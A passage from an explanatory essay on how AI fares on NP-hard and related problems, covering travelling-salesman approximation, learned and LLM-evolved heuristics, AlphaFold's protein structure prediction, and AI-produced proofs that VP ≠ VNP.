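The algorithm may do much better than these numbers. It chooses its random tree using a relaxation, which allows a solution to use fractions of links. The fractions at each city must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each city once. The fractions on the links between any group of cities and the rest must add up to at least 2, which stops the solution from splitting into separate loops. The relaxation's shortest solution is never longer than the shortest tour, and the four-thirds conjecture is that the shortest tour is at most 4/3 times as long as that solution.

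The conjectured ratio comes from examples such as two small triangles of cities, with three long rows of cities joining their corners. The relaxation can use each row once and half of every triangle side, for a total of about three row lengths. A tour must cross between the triangles an even number of times, so it has to cover one row there and back, for a total of about four. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) proved in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* that the random-tree algorithm guarantees 10/7 on a class of instances that includes examples with this gap. They see no reason to think the analysis for general instances is tight.

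Guaranteeing a ratio below 111/110, or about 1.009, is NP-hard even if distances obey the triangle inequality. Nagda and colleagues proved this using a gadget with 12 points and 20 edges that they found with AlphaEvolve, in the same paper as their Max-4-Cut gadget. The previous limit was 117/116, and the first explicit one, from 1999, was 5381/5380. Nobody knows which ratios between 1.009 and 1.5 are achievable. OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which has a Lean certificate but no peer review, does not close this gap through Raghavendra's theorem, because that theorem covers only constraint satisfaction problems.

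In *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026) claim a ratio of 89/64, or about 1.391, for the special case where the distance between two points is the fewest steps between them in a network. The previous record of 7/5, or 1.4, had stood for 14 years.

*Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) studies distances for which every detour is longer than the direct route by at least a fixed proportion. This can happen when a driver spends time at each stop. For example, if every stop takes ten minutes and no drive between stops takes more than 20, going direct takes at most three quarters as long as a detour through another stop. In that case, the paper's algorithm lowers the guaranteed ratio from about 1.42 to 1.29. The ratio applies to the total time, including the time spent at stops, which is the same for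 every route. GPT-5.6 helped with the hardness gadgets and some of the inequalities.

In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee any ratio above 1 for straight-line distances in the plane. Arora's algorithm repeatedly divides the map into quarters and lets the tour cross each boundary only at a limited number of evenly spaced gates. It finds the best paths through each small square for every combination of gates, then joins the squares into larger ones. Using the gates lengthens the tour slightly, and adding more gates reduces the extra length.

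The strong claim about approximation therefore holds for maps in the plane, at least in theory. But Arora's original algorithm has a running-time bound of about n(log n)^(c/ε), where ε is the permitted excess over the shortest tour and c is a constant. If c is 1, logarithms are to base 2 and ε is 1 per cent, the bound for 1,000 cities is more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Later versions are much faster, but people who plan routes still rely on heuristics.

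| Distances | Best guaranteed ratio | Ratio that is NP-hard to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | None | Every fixed ratio |
| Any that obey the triangle inequality | Just under 3/2 | 111/110 |
| Number of steps in a network | 89/64 (preprint) | Slightly above 1 |
| Always 1 or 2 | 8/7 | 2639/2634 (preprint) |
| Straight lines in the plane | Any ratio above 1 | None |

### Classical programs

The usual heuristics start with a complete tour and keep improving it. The simplest, called 2-opt, removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way round if this shortens the tour. Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan's 1973 method makes longer chains of changes. It removes a link, adds a shorter one from a loose end, removes another link to make room, and continues as long as the links it has removed are longer in total than those it has added. Keld Helsgaun's 2000 program, LKH, is a refined version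 that can exchange five links in one step and considers only a few promising links at each city.

In experiments on random points in the plane, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch compared tours with a lower bound from the relaxation. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave tours about 25 per cent above the bound. Christofides' algorithm was about 10 per cent above it, 2-opt about 5 per cent and Lin–Kernighan about 2 per cent. The bound is typically a little under 1 per cent below the shortest tour, and LKH usually closes nearly all of the gap between Lin–Kernighan's tours and the shortest. Christofides' algorithm has by far the best guarantee of the methods they compared, but 2-opt does better on these points, even though it has no fixed guarantee when distances need only obey the triangle inequality.

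Proving that a tour is the shortest takes much longer than finding it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 0.01 per cent too long. They proved it was the shortest only in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor.

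Exact solvers such as Concorde get their lower bounds from the relaxation. They solve it, look for a rule that every real tour obeys but the fractional solution breaks, add the rule and solve again. When they find no more useful rules, they split the problem into cases, such as tours with and without a particular link. *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* (2026) shows that finding a broken rule can be NP-hard for one well-known family of rules. Solvers can search for these rules with heuristics, because missing one slows the solver but does not make the final answer wrong.

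In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and several colleagues used Concorde to solve an 85,900-city instance to proven optimality. The cities were locations on a computer chip, and the computation took about 136 years of processor time. The team later published data that let others check the proof.

Even small instances can be hard. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed maps on which the shortest tour is nearly 4/3 times the relaxation's value. Concorde needs several days to solve one with only 200 cities, more than a million times as long as it needs for an ordinary map of similar size. Real maps seldom look like this, so the approximations that work in practice depend on the structure of typical instances, not on any guarantee.

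### How learned route planners work

Some neural networks construct a tour one city at a time. Given the current city and the unvisited ones, the network outputs a probability for each possible next city. Other networks process the whole map once and predict how likely each link between cities is to belong to the shortest tour, and an ordinary search then assembles a tour from the likely links. Networks can also start with a complete tour and choose which links to exchange, replacing the hand-written rules in methods like Lin–Kernighan.

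Researchers train these networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce tours from a solver such as LKH. In reinforcement learning, the network generates tours, and training makes the choices that led to shorter tours more likely.

*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that most learned planners still lose to the best classical programs. Thyssens and colleagues argue that the usual tests put networks at a disadvantage, because each test map consists of new random points with nothing to learn from. A delivery company, by contrast, visits many of the same customers repeatedly. To imitate this, they fixed a set of 200, 500 or 10,000 locations and drew both the training and the test maps from it, with 100 locations in each map. The networks then came closer to matching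 LKH-3 and a leading vehicle-routing program, and reportedly won in some cases.

The setting is realistic, but the maps are small. Concorde usually solves a 100-city map to proven optimality within seconds, and LKH almost always finds the shortest tour at this size. A network therefore has almost no room to find shorter tours for the plain travelling salesman problem, and its main possible advantage is speed. Vehicle routing leaves more room for improvement, since several vehicles with limited capacity share the customers and exact solutions are much harder to find.

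*Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, by Min and Gomes (2026), prioritises speed. Their network scores each city for each position in the tour, and a standard matching algorithm turns the table of scores into a valid tour. The network learns without solved examples by minimising a smooth version of the tour's length. It handles maps in batches within milliseconds. On maps of 100, 200 and 500 cities, it consistently beats rules that go to the nearest unvisited city.

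That is a weak baseline for route planning, where 2-opt does far better with a few lines of code. Min and Gomes respond to the earlier criticism that graph networks lose to greedy algorithms by using the comparison as a test of what the network has learned. A greedy rule uses only local information, so a network that beats it without any search must have learned something about the tour as a whole. This is a reasonable scientific point, but it doesn't give a delivery company a reason to switch. Min and Gomes also trained a separate network for each size, and the one for 500 cities needed five million training maps and 16 GPUs.

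### Larger and different maps

A network's results can get much worse on maps that differ from its training data. In 2023, Fu Luo and colleagues tested POMO, a well-known tour-constructing network trained on maps of 100 random cities. Its tours were about 0.1 per cent too long on new maps of that size, but 22 per cent too long on maps of 500 cities and 41 per cent on maps of 1,000, where the nearest-city rule typically does better. Their own network, also trained on 100-city maps, was only about 3 per cent off at 1,000 cities, so a better design can reduce the problem.

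Part of the difficulty, as Thyssens and colleagues point out, is that the nearest neighbour gets closer when more cities share the same area. With 10,000 cities in a square instead of 100, typical gaps are a tenth as long, so a network that learned which links count as short at one scale may misjudge links at another. LKH is less sensitive to this because it compares each change with the current tour.

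Combining a network with a classical search can hide how little the network contributes. In 2024, Yifan Xia and colleagues examined methods in which a network predicts which links are likely to belong to a good tour and a search then builds the tour. They replaced the network with a simple formula that favours short links and has one adjustable number. With the same search, the formula did better than the trained networks on maps with up to 10,000 cities.

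Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Tackling GNARLy Problems* that solvers found by reinforcement learning still lag behind traditional ones, with few exceptions. They think the case for learning is stronger for problems where nobody has built a powerful solver, such as designing networks that stay connected when parts fail. LKH and Concorde took several decades of work, and a company with an unusual routing problem may have no equivalent solver.

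### What labelled examples leave out

Training data can be improved only so far if it has to be generated quickly. Gal Yehuda, Moshe Gabel and Assaf Schuster argued in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) that if a program quickly produces correctly labelled examples of an NP-hard problem, they come only from an easier part of the problem.

When the answer to "Does this map have a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is yes, such a tour is a short certificate. When the answer is no, nobody knows of a short certificate in general. A fast program that used coin tosses to generate correctly labelled maps, and could produce every possible map, would provide one. For any map whose answer is no, some sequence of tosses would make the program output that map with the label "no". That sequence would be a short certificate, because anyone could rerun the program with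 the same tosses and get the same label.

Every "no" would then have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP, the class of problems with short certificates for "no". Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, the program cannot produce some of the maps, however long it runs. The maps it can produce have short certificates for both "yes" and "no", so, like factoring, they form a problem that is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

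The easier part may even be trivial. Yehuda and his colleagues give an example in which superficial features of the generated data reveal the label. They also tested networks on the database problem of deciding whether every answer to one query is always an answer to another, and found that biased data made the networks look better than they were.

The theorem does not establish how many instances a program misses, or that a network trained on the other instances would fail on the missed ones. Yehuda and his colleagues claim only that data is difficult to obtain, and they accept that an application may not need the full NP-hard problem. The argument also does not cover labelling by a slow program. Researchers can run Concorde for as long as it takes on maps of 100 cities, though this soon becomes impractical as maps get larger.

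Schutz and colleagues point out that the analysis does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training signal is the length of a tour. A program can calculate that length without knowing the shortest tour, so the maps can come from anywhere. The same is true of Min and Gomes's method. But without labels, the network gets no information about how far its tours are from the best. The Karp–Lipton limit on exact solutions also still applies.

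### Heuristics evolved by language models

A language model can also write the heuristic, which then runs as an ordinary program. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, works much like it but rewrites only one short function. It produced new rules for online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible, placing each item before the next arrives. A standard rule called Best Fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's rules used fewer bins than Best Fit in the published tests. Papers on two later systems, EoH and ReEvo, report further gains and apply the approach to routing.

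In 2025, Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart criticised this work for testing on too few kinds of instance. They compared the evolved rules with simple ones on a large collection of bin-packing benchmarks and found that most of the evolved rules did not generalise well. They questioned whether rules that outperform simple ones only on a narrow range of instances are worth the considerable resources needed to produce them.

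Results in *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) support the criticism, although the paper proposes a new system of the same type. The table shows how far each method's bin count was above a lower bound.

| Method | 200–500 items, bin capacity 100 | 10,000 items, bin capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 6.27% | 0.50% |
| FunSearch, published rule | 25.10% | 12.11% |
| EoH, published rule | 12.16% | 0.42% |
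| ReEvo, published rule | 8.77% | 0.25% |
| EoH-S, set of rules | 5.15% | 0.10% |

The published rules of EoH and ReEvo do better than Best Fit on the large instances but worse on the small ones, and FunSearch's rule does much worse on both. EoH-S has an advantage over the other evolved rules on the small instances because it was trained on them, but Best Fit had no training. When Liu and colleagues reran the three older systems on the same training instances, the resulting rules scored between 6.04 and 6.23 per cent on the small ones, only slightly better than Best Fit.

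EoH-S addresses this criticism by evolving a small set of rules with different strengths, rather than one rule meant to work everywhere. It counts only the best result for each instance. This scoring overstates performance in online packing, because someone who must place each item as it arrives can't know which rule will turn out best. It isn't a problem in routing, where a planner can run every rule and keep the shortest tour.

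A narrow rule can still be useful to a warehouse that packs similar goods every day, just as a network can suit a company with regular customers. But the routing rules that EoH-S evolves only choose the next stop, so they build a tour once and never revise it. Liu and colleagues measure how much longer these tours are than LKH's.

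## Protein structure: a learned shortcut to a problem proved NP-hard

Protein structure prediction is the best example for the view that AI can find good approximations for hard problems. A neural network overtook the older programs within a few years, even though theorists had proved simplified versions of the problem NP-hard in the 1990s. Those older programs were much weaker than the ones learned route planners compete with, which already find nearly perfect tours.

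A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, built from 20 standard kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence from DNA, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The prediction problem is to work out the shape from the sequence.

### Folding on a grid

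In 1985, Ken Dill proposed a simplified version called the HP model. It has only two kinds of amino acid, H for those that avoid water and P for those that don't. The protein is a string of beads on a grid, with consecutive beads on neighbouring points and no two beads on the same point. Each pair of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by 1, and the aim is to find the fold with the lowest energy.

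BLOPIG's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the smallest interesting example, the chain HPPH. The chain has energy 0 when straight and −1 when bent into a U, which brings its two ends together. Longer chains soon become difficult. A chain of 100 beads on a square grid has more than 10⁴² possible shapes.

Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard. They designed sequences whose H beads would ideally pack into a cube. The chain can reach that shape if and only if a certain set of items fits exactly into a set of bins. The same year, Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that the problem is also NP-hard on a square grid, by translating the Hamiltonian cycle problem into sequences.

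These proofs concern algorithms that find the exact minimum for every possible sequence, including sequences that encode bins or networks. There is no known reason for a natural protein to resemble those encoding sequences.

*Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) gives a fast approximation algorithm that is guaranteed to achieve at least about three eighths of the greatest possible number of contacts. If the points of the cubic grid are coloured like a chessboard, the chain alternates between black and white points, so an H bead at an even position in the chain can touch only H beads at odd positions. Each bead has six neighbouring points and the chain occupies two, which leaves room for four contacts. If m is the number of even or odd H beads, whichever is smaller, no fold can have more than about 4m contacts. The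 algorithm lines up even H beads against odd ones and gets about 1.5m contacts.

This guarantee doesn't help a biologist, because a fold with three eighths of the contacts may look nothing like the best one. Conversely, a predicted structure of a real protein can have every atom close to its true position but a very high energy, because two atoms overlap slightly. An approximation ratio for energy is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a shape is, which is what biologists want to know.

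### Why natural proteins are easier

American Scientist (1998) describes a puzzle that Cyrus Levinthal raised thirty years earlier. A typical protein has so many possible shapes that trying them all would take eons, but real proteins fold quickly. Fraenkel, who published an early hardness proof for a folding model in 1993, says they take about a second.

Proteins manage this because they don't try every shape. In a protein that folds well, many partly folded shapes already have lower energy than the loose chain, so random motion tends to carry the chain towards its final form. Most random sequences have no single stable shape, but evolution favours sequences that fold well, since a chain that wandered among shapes or stuck to its neighbours would be useless or harmful to the organism.

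If a protein folds in a second, a faithful simulation of that second would find its shape without an exponential search. But simulating even a tiny fraction of a second takes a lot of computation. Fraenkel cites an estimate from 1988 that a billionth of a second took about 150 hours on a mainframe, so a full second would have taken 17 million years. Computers have since become much faster, and in 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins that fold unusually fast. The simulated proteins repeatedly reached their natural shapes. For most proteins, simulation still takes too much computation to be practical.

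A natural protein need not reach its lowest possible energy either. *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model*, by Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues, describes it as widely accepted that the natural state is the global minimum, but serpins, which block certain enzymes, are among the exceptions. They fold into one shape and switch to a more stable one when they trap an enzyme, so a program that found the minimum would give the wrong shape for a serpin that has not yet trapped an enzyme.

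### How AlphaFold uses evolution

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, describes two approaches to predicting protein structure. One is to calculate physical forces, which had proved very difficult even for moderately sized proteins. The other is to use evidence from evolutionary history, and AlphaFold 2 builds mainly on this approach.

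The program first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms. It arranges their sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to vary together in evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, a mutation that makes one larger may damage the protein unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Two columns that change together therefore suggest that those positions are close in space.

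A neural network takes this table and a second one, which has an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. Some updates to the pair table involve three positions at a time, which helps keep the distances consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The last part of the network converts the tables into atomic coordinates, and the program feeds the result back in for further rounds. The program also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is likely to be.

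DeepMind trained the network on structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years, around 170,000 of them, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. The network does not calculate an energy or prove that its answer is a minimum. Like any polynomial-size network, it could not solve every HP instance exactly unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, but its users do not need exact solutions to every instance.

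The decisive test came in 2020 at CASP14, part of a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most of these proteins are harder to predict than a recently solved structure picked at random. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 had an average GDT_TS score of 0.88 over 96 targets. GDT_TS averages the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The typical error along the chain's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

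### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

Progress on single proteins has since slowed, partly because little is left to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold on their own, and reports that predictors missed none of the target folds in the 2024 round. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) sees barely any room for improvement in the backbone, though local details and the effects of mutations remain difficult to predict.

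Complexes of several proteins are much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 per cent of its targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. The results of the next round, CASP17, came out at the end of November 2026. Xinhua (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. Rankings don't show how accurate the winning structures were. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects from the structures they produce.

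General-purpose AI models are still far behind specialised ones at predicting protein structure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests, but were clearly weak at predicting complete structures. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38, compared with 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. OpenAI ran these tests itself and described them in a preprint.

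Another preprint shows how much AI coding agents rely on databases of sequences and structures to predict protein structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on CASP16 structures without specialised neural networks. The best agent averaged 56.9 out of 100 on GDT_TS with access to the databases and 24.1 without them. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close match among known structures, but scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 where a search found no match. Physical energy calculations were barely better than guessing at picking the more accurate of an agent's two attempts. The agents' reliance on databases qualifies the abstract's conclusion that people have "totally underestimated" them.

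### Proteins with few relatives

If AlphaFold's shortcut depends on evolutionary records, it should do badly on proteins that have few. *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* (Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 5 and 30 per cent of the proteins in eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, have no detectable relatives in known families. The study tested AlphaFold 2 and two other programs on 8,974 groups of these "orphan" proteins from worms that attack crops. Average confidence was low for all three programs, below 70 out of 100. Nobody has measured these structures, so the errors are unknown, but the programs' predictions differed most where confidence was lowest. The predictions still matched on about 70 per cent of the local elements, such as helices.

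*GhostFold* measures accuracy directly on 36 natural orphans with known structures. For 12 of them, none of the tested methods found an accurate structure. The GhostFold method gives AlphaFold 2 an artificial alignment in place of the missing relatives, and AlphaFold 2's predictions were generally more accurate with it than without it. Since the same network improved with a better input, lack of information seems to explain much of the failure.

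Missing data probably also explains much of the trouble current methods have with antibodies, which CASP (2026) calls "a major failure area." The body develops the binding parts of an antibody within weeks, so they have no long shared evolutionary history with the molecule they attach to. For drug molecules, there are too few measured structures. IRIB News, citing Nature, reports that a group of pharmaceutical companies made the OpenFold3 model considerably more accurate by training it on more than 20,000 unpublished structures.

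An orphan protein's sequence still normally determines its shape, so with a fast enough computer and accurate physics, one could simulate the folding without data on related proteins. Evolutionary data is a substitute for that simulation, which takes a lot of computing because it has so many tiny steps. This is a different difficulty from the one in the NP-hardness proofs.

### Several shapes and altered sequences

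Some proteins have more than one stable shape. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one end of the chain is a pair of helices that refolds into a barrel of flat strands when the protein binds to the machinery that reads genes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined more than 280,000 predictions from versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The success rate was 35 per cent on fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and they found that some of the successes came from memorised structures.

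A lack of related sequences can't fully explain this. The review *Fold-switching proteins* reports that the programs miss the second shape even when the alignment contains clear evidence of it. One likely reason is that their designers trained them to give one structure for each sequence, while biologists want to know both. More examples of proteins with two measured shapes might help. Nothing in the evidence suggests that NP-hardness is the cause, and the proteins themselves fold into both shapes.

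In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on sequences that evolution would probably have rejected. In 200 proteins, they replaced amino acids, mostly near the middle of the chain, with unsuitable ones, such as a large water-loving one in place of a small water-avoiding one. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins when 40 per cent of the amino acids had been replaced. The predicted fold usually collapsed only at 70 per cent.

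AlphaFold 3 was probably wrong about most of the altered proteins, though some may fold normally, and Feldman and colleagues did not make them in a laboratory to check. Natural relatives can have the same shape even when well over half their amino acids differ. But Feldman and colleagues argue that natural selection has filtered those differences, whereas they chose theirs to be as disruptive as possible. The program's confidence scores are also worrying. With 20 per cent of the amino acids replaced, the average score was still 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

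Masters, Mahmoud and Lill ran a similar test on the pockets where small molecules bind to proteins (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, 2025). They replaced every amino acid lining a pocket with a bulky one that should have filled the space. Two of the four programs they tested still put the molecule entirely inside, in some cases with atoms overlapping. In a larger test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in place after the researchers disrupted the pocket.

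Checking whether atoms overlap is easy, so computational hardness can't explain these errors. Missing data is a plausible cause, because the training structures come almost entirely from stable natural proteins and include few examples of mutations that destroy a fold. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that the errors may come from the network's design, or from the alignment of natural relatives outweighing the changes in the altered sequence.

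### What follows for other hard problems

The proofs about the HP model are still correct, but they were a poor guide to whether computers could predict the shapes of natural proteins. A proof of worst-case hardness alone is therefore weak evidence that AI will fail on instances found in nature. The origin of those instances and the available records of similar ones matter more. Evolution removed most proteins that fold badly and left millions of related sequences to compare. Designers of encryption, by contrast, try to ensure that one key reveals nothing about another.

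AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure in minutes, but it first had to be trained on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Its success gives much less reason for optimism about problems without many solved examples. That success also does not automatically extend to protein sequences that people invent, so designers still have to make their proteins and test them in a laboratory.

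## The permanent and matrix multiplication: AI-produced proofs that no shortcut exists

The hardness proofs for protein folding rule out a fast exact algorithm only if P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-produced proofs that rule out shortcuts for some basic calculations without relying on any unproved assumption. These proofs cover only methods built from arithmetic operations. They have Lean certificates, but few people, if any, have read the proofs in full.

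### Two sums that differ only in their signs

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For larger square matrices, both use every product of one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A matrix with 13 rows and 13 columns has more than six billion such products, as NDTV points out.

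The determinant has a well-known shortcut, Gaussian elimination. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, because the extra products cancel in pairs. For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows 1, 2 and 0, −2. Only one product is now non-zero, so the determinant is −2. A 13 × 13 determinant takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions this way. For the permanent, the extra products don't cancel, and the same row subtraction changes the example's value from 10 to −2.

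Herbert Ryser found a more modest shortcut for the permanent in 1963. Multiplying the row totals of the example gives (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. This includes two unwanted products, 1 × 3 and 2 × 4, which take both numbers from the same column. Subtracting them leaves 10. For n columns, the method adds or subtracts one product of row totals for each selection of columns, so it needs about 2ⁿ products. This number still grows exponentially, but at n = 50 it is about 10¹⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁶⁴ products in the definition.

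A matrix of 0s and 1s can have a row for each worker, a column for each job, and a 1 wherever the worker can do the job. Its permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. Finding one such assignment is easy, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity, a later theorem by Seinosuke Toda shows that a fast method for the permanent would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so even P = NP would not obviously provide such a method.

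### Circuits that add and multiply

An arithmetic circuit starts with variables and constants, and each step adds or multiplies two values it already has. Reusing values can greatly reduce the number of steps. For example, a circuit can compute x⁸ with three multiplications by squaring x to get x², then squaring twice more. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₁₀₀) expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but a circuit can compute it in only 199 steps. So the huge number of terms in the permanent doesn't prove that it is hard to compute.

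Valiant used these circuits to define algebraic counterparts of P and NP, as *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and circuit size all grow polynomially. The determinant belongs to VP because a method published by Stuart Berkowitz in 1984 computes it without the divisions in Gaussian elimination. Summing a polynomial in VP over every combination of 0 and 1 for some of its variables gives a polynomial in VNP. These combinations correspond to the possible certificates in an NP problem, but VNP involves adding up a value for every certificate rather than determining whether any of them passes a check.

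The permanent is the hardest polynomial in VNP because any other can be written as the permanent of a matrix that is only polynomially larger. If the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, so would every polynomial in VNP, and VP would equal VNP. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) explains the proof, which first writes the expression inside a VNP polynomial's defining Boolean sum as a permanent, then removes the summed variables one at a time, enlarging the matrix slightly each time. The removal step fails for the determinant.

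One could also try to turn the permanent into a determinant. In the example, changing the 2 to −2 is enough, since the matrix with rows 1, −2 and 3, 4 has determinant 10. With three or more rows, changing signs doesn't work for every matrix, but the permanent can always be written as the determinant of a larger matrix. For a matrix with n rows, the best general construction uses one with 2ⁿ − 1 rows. A construction of polynomial size would have given a fast method for computing the permanent.

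### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another a few hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares their lower bounds for circuits that compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Anthropic's is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω means "at least some constant times", for large n. If the permanent is written as a determinant, the number of rows in that determinant must grow at least as fast as Anthropic's bound.

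Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), for some constant c. Because the exponent keeps growing, though very slowly, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. If c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2 (again an arbitrary choice), it overtakes n³ only when the matrix has about 134 million rows. With the same choices, OpenAI's bound overtakes n³ at about 2 × 10²⁴ rows. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, so the smallest possible size could lie anywhere in an enormous range. Neither theorem rules out a circuit that would be fast on every matrix people are likely to encounter.

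Even so, the result is a large advance on an earlier lower bound for the permanent, n² log log n, which is barely more than the number of entries in the matrix. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson had called that earlier bound the one that excited him most among a group of recent advances.

According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof has two cases. One uses rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix, and the other uses diagonalisation, the method behind Turing's halting proof. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation lets both proofs avoid an obstacle that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs rely on an easily tested property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. For ordinary circuits, such a test would also break widely used kinds of encryption, so this type of proof cannot succeed if that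 encryption is secure.

Both bounds apply in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems −1 equals 1, so the permanent equals the determinant. Anthropic's paper also claims a similar bound, with no exceptions, for a polynomial that adds up the Hamiltonian cycles of a network, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*.

Anthropic's Lean proof runs to about 73,000 lines, and Root.cz reports that three independently written checking programs have accepted it. 张 (2026) reported on 26 November in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof. As with the Unique Games proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper. A mismatch matters less here because two laboratories produced separate formal proofs, and the conclusion would fail only if both misstated the theorem. In РБК-Україна's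 *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented but said that researchers need time to study the proofs and find out where else the methods apply.

### Why ordinary programs may escape the bound

An arithmetic circuit has to compute the permanent as a polynomial whose variables are the matrix entries. An ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits, compare two numbers and choose its next step based on the result. It only has to be correct for the numbers it receives, which might all be 0 or 1. VP ≠ VNP therefore does not rule out a fast program for counting job assignments, and P versus NP remains open.

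Fortnow gives an example of how different arithmetic and Boolean circuits can be. One can test whether a small arithmetic circuit always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers, because a non-zero polynomial of modest degree is zero at very few points. The matching question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the circuit output true, is NP-hard even for two layers of ANDs and ORs.

Peter Bürgisser showed that, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, polynomial-size Boolean circuits would solve NP-hard problems if VP equalled VNP. The new proofs rule out that route to such circuits, but his result doesn't let us infer P ≠ NP from them. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, and he raised it to 96 after these proofs.

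The theorem also doesn't cover trained neural networks. They consist mostly of additions and multiplications, but nearly all of them include a step that requires a comparison, such as replacing negative values with zero.

### Approximating the polynomial and estimating its value

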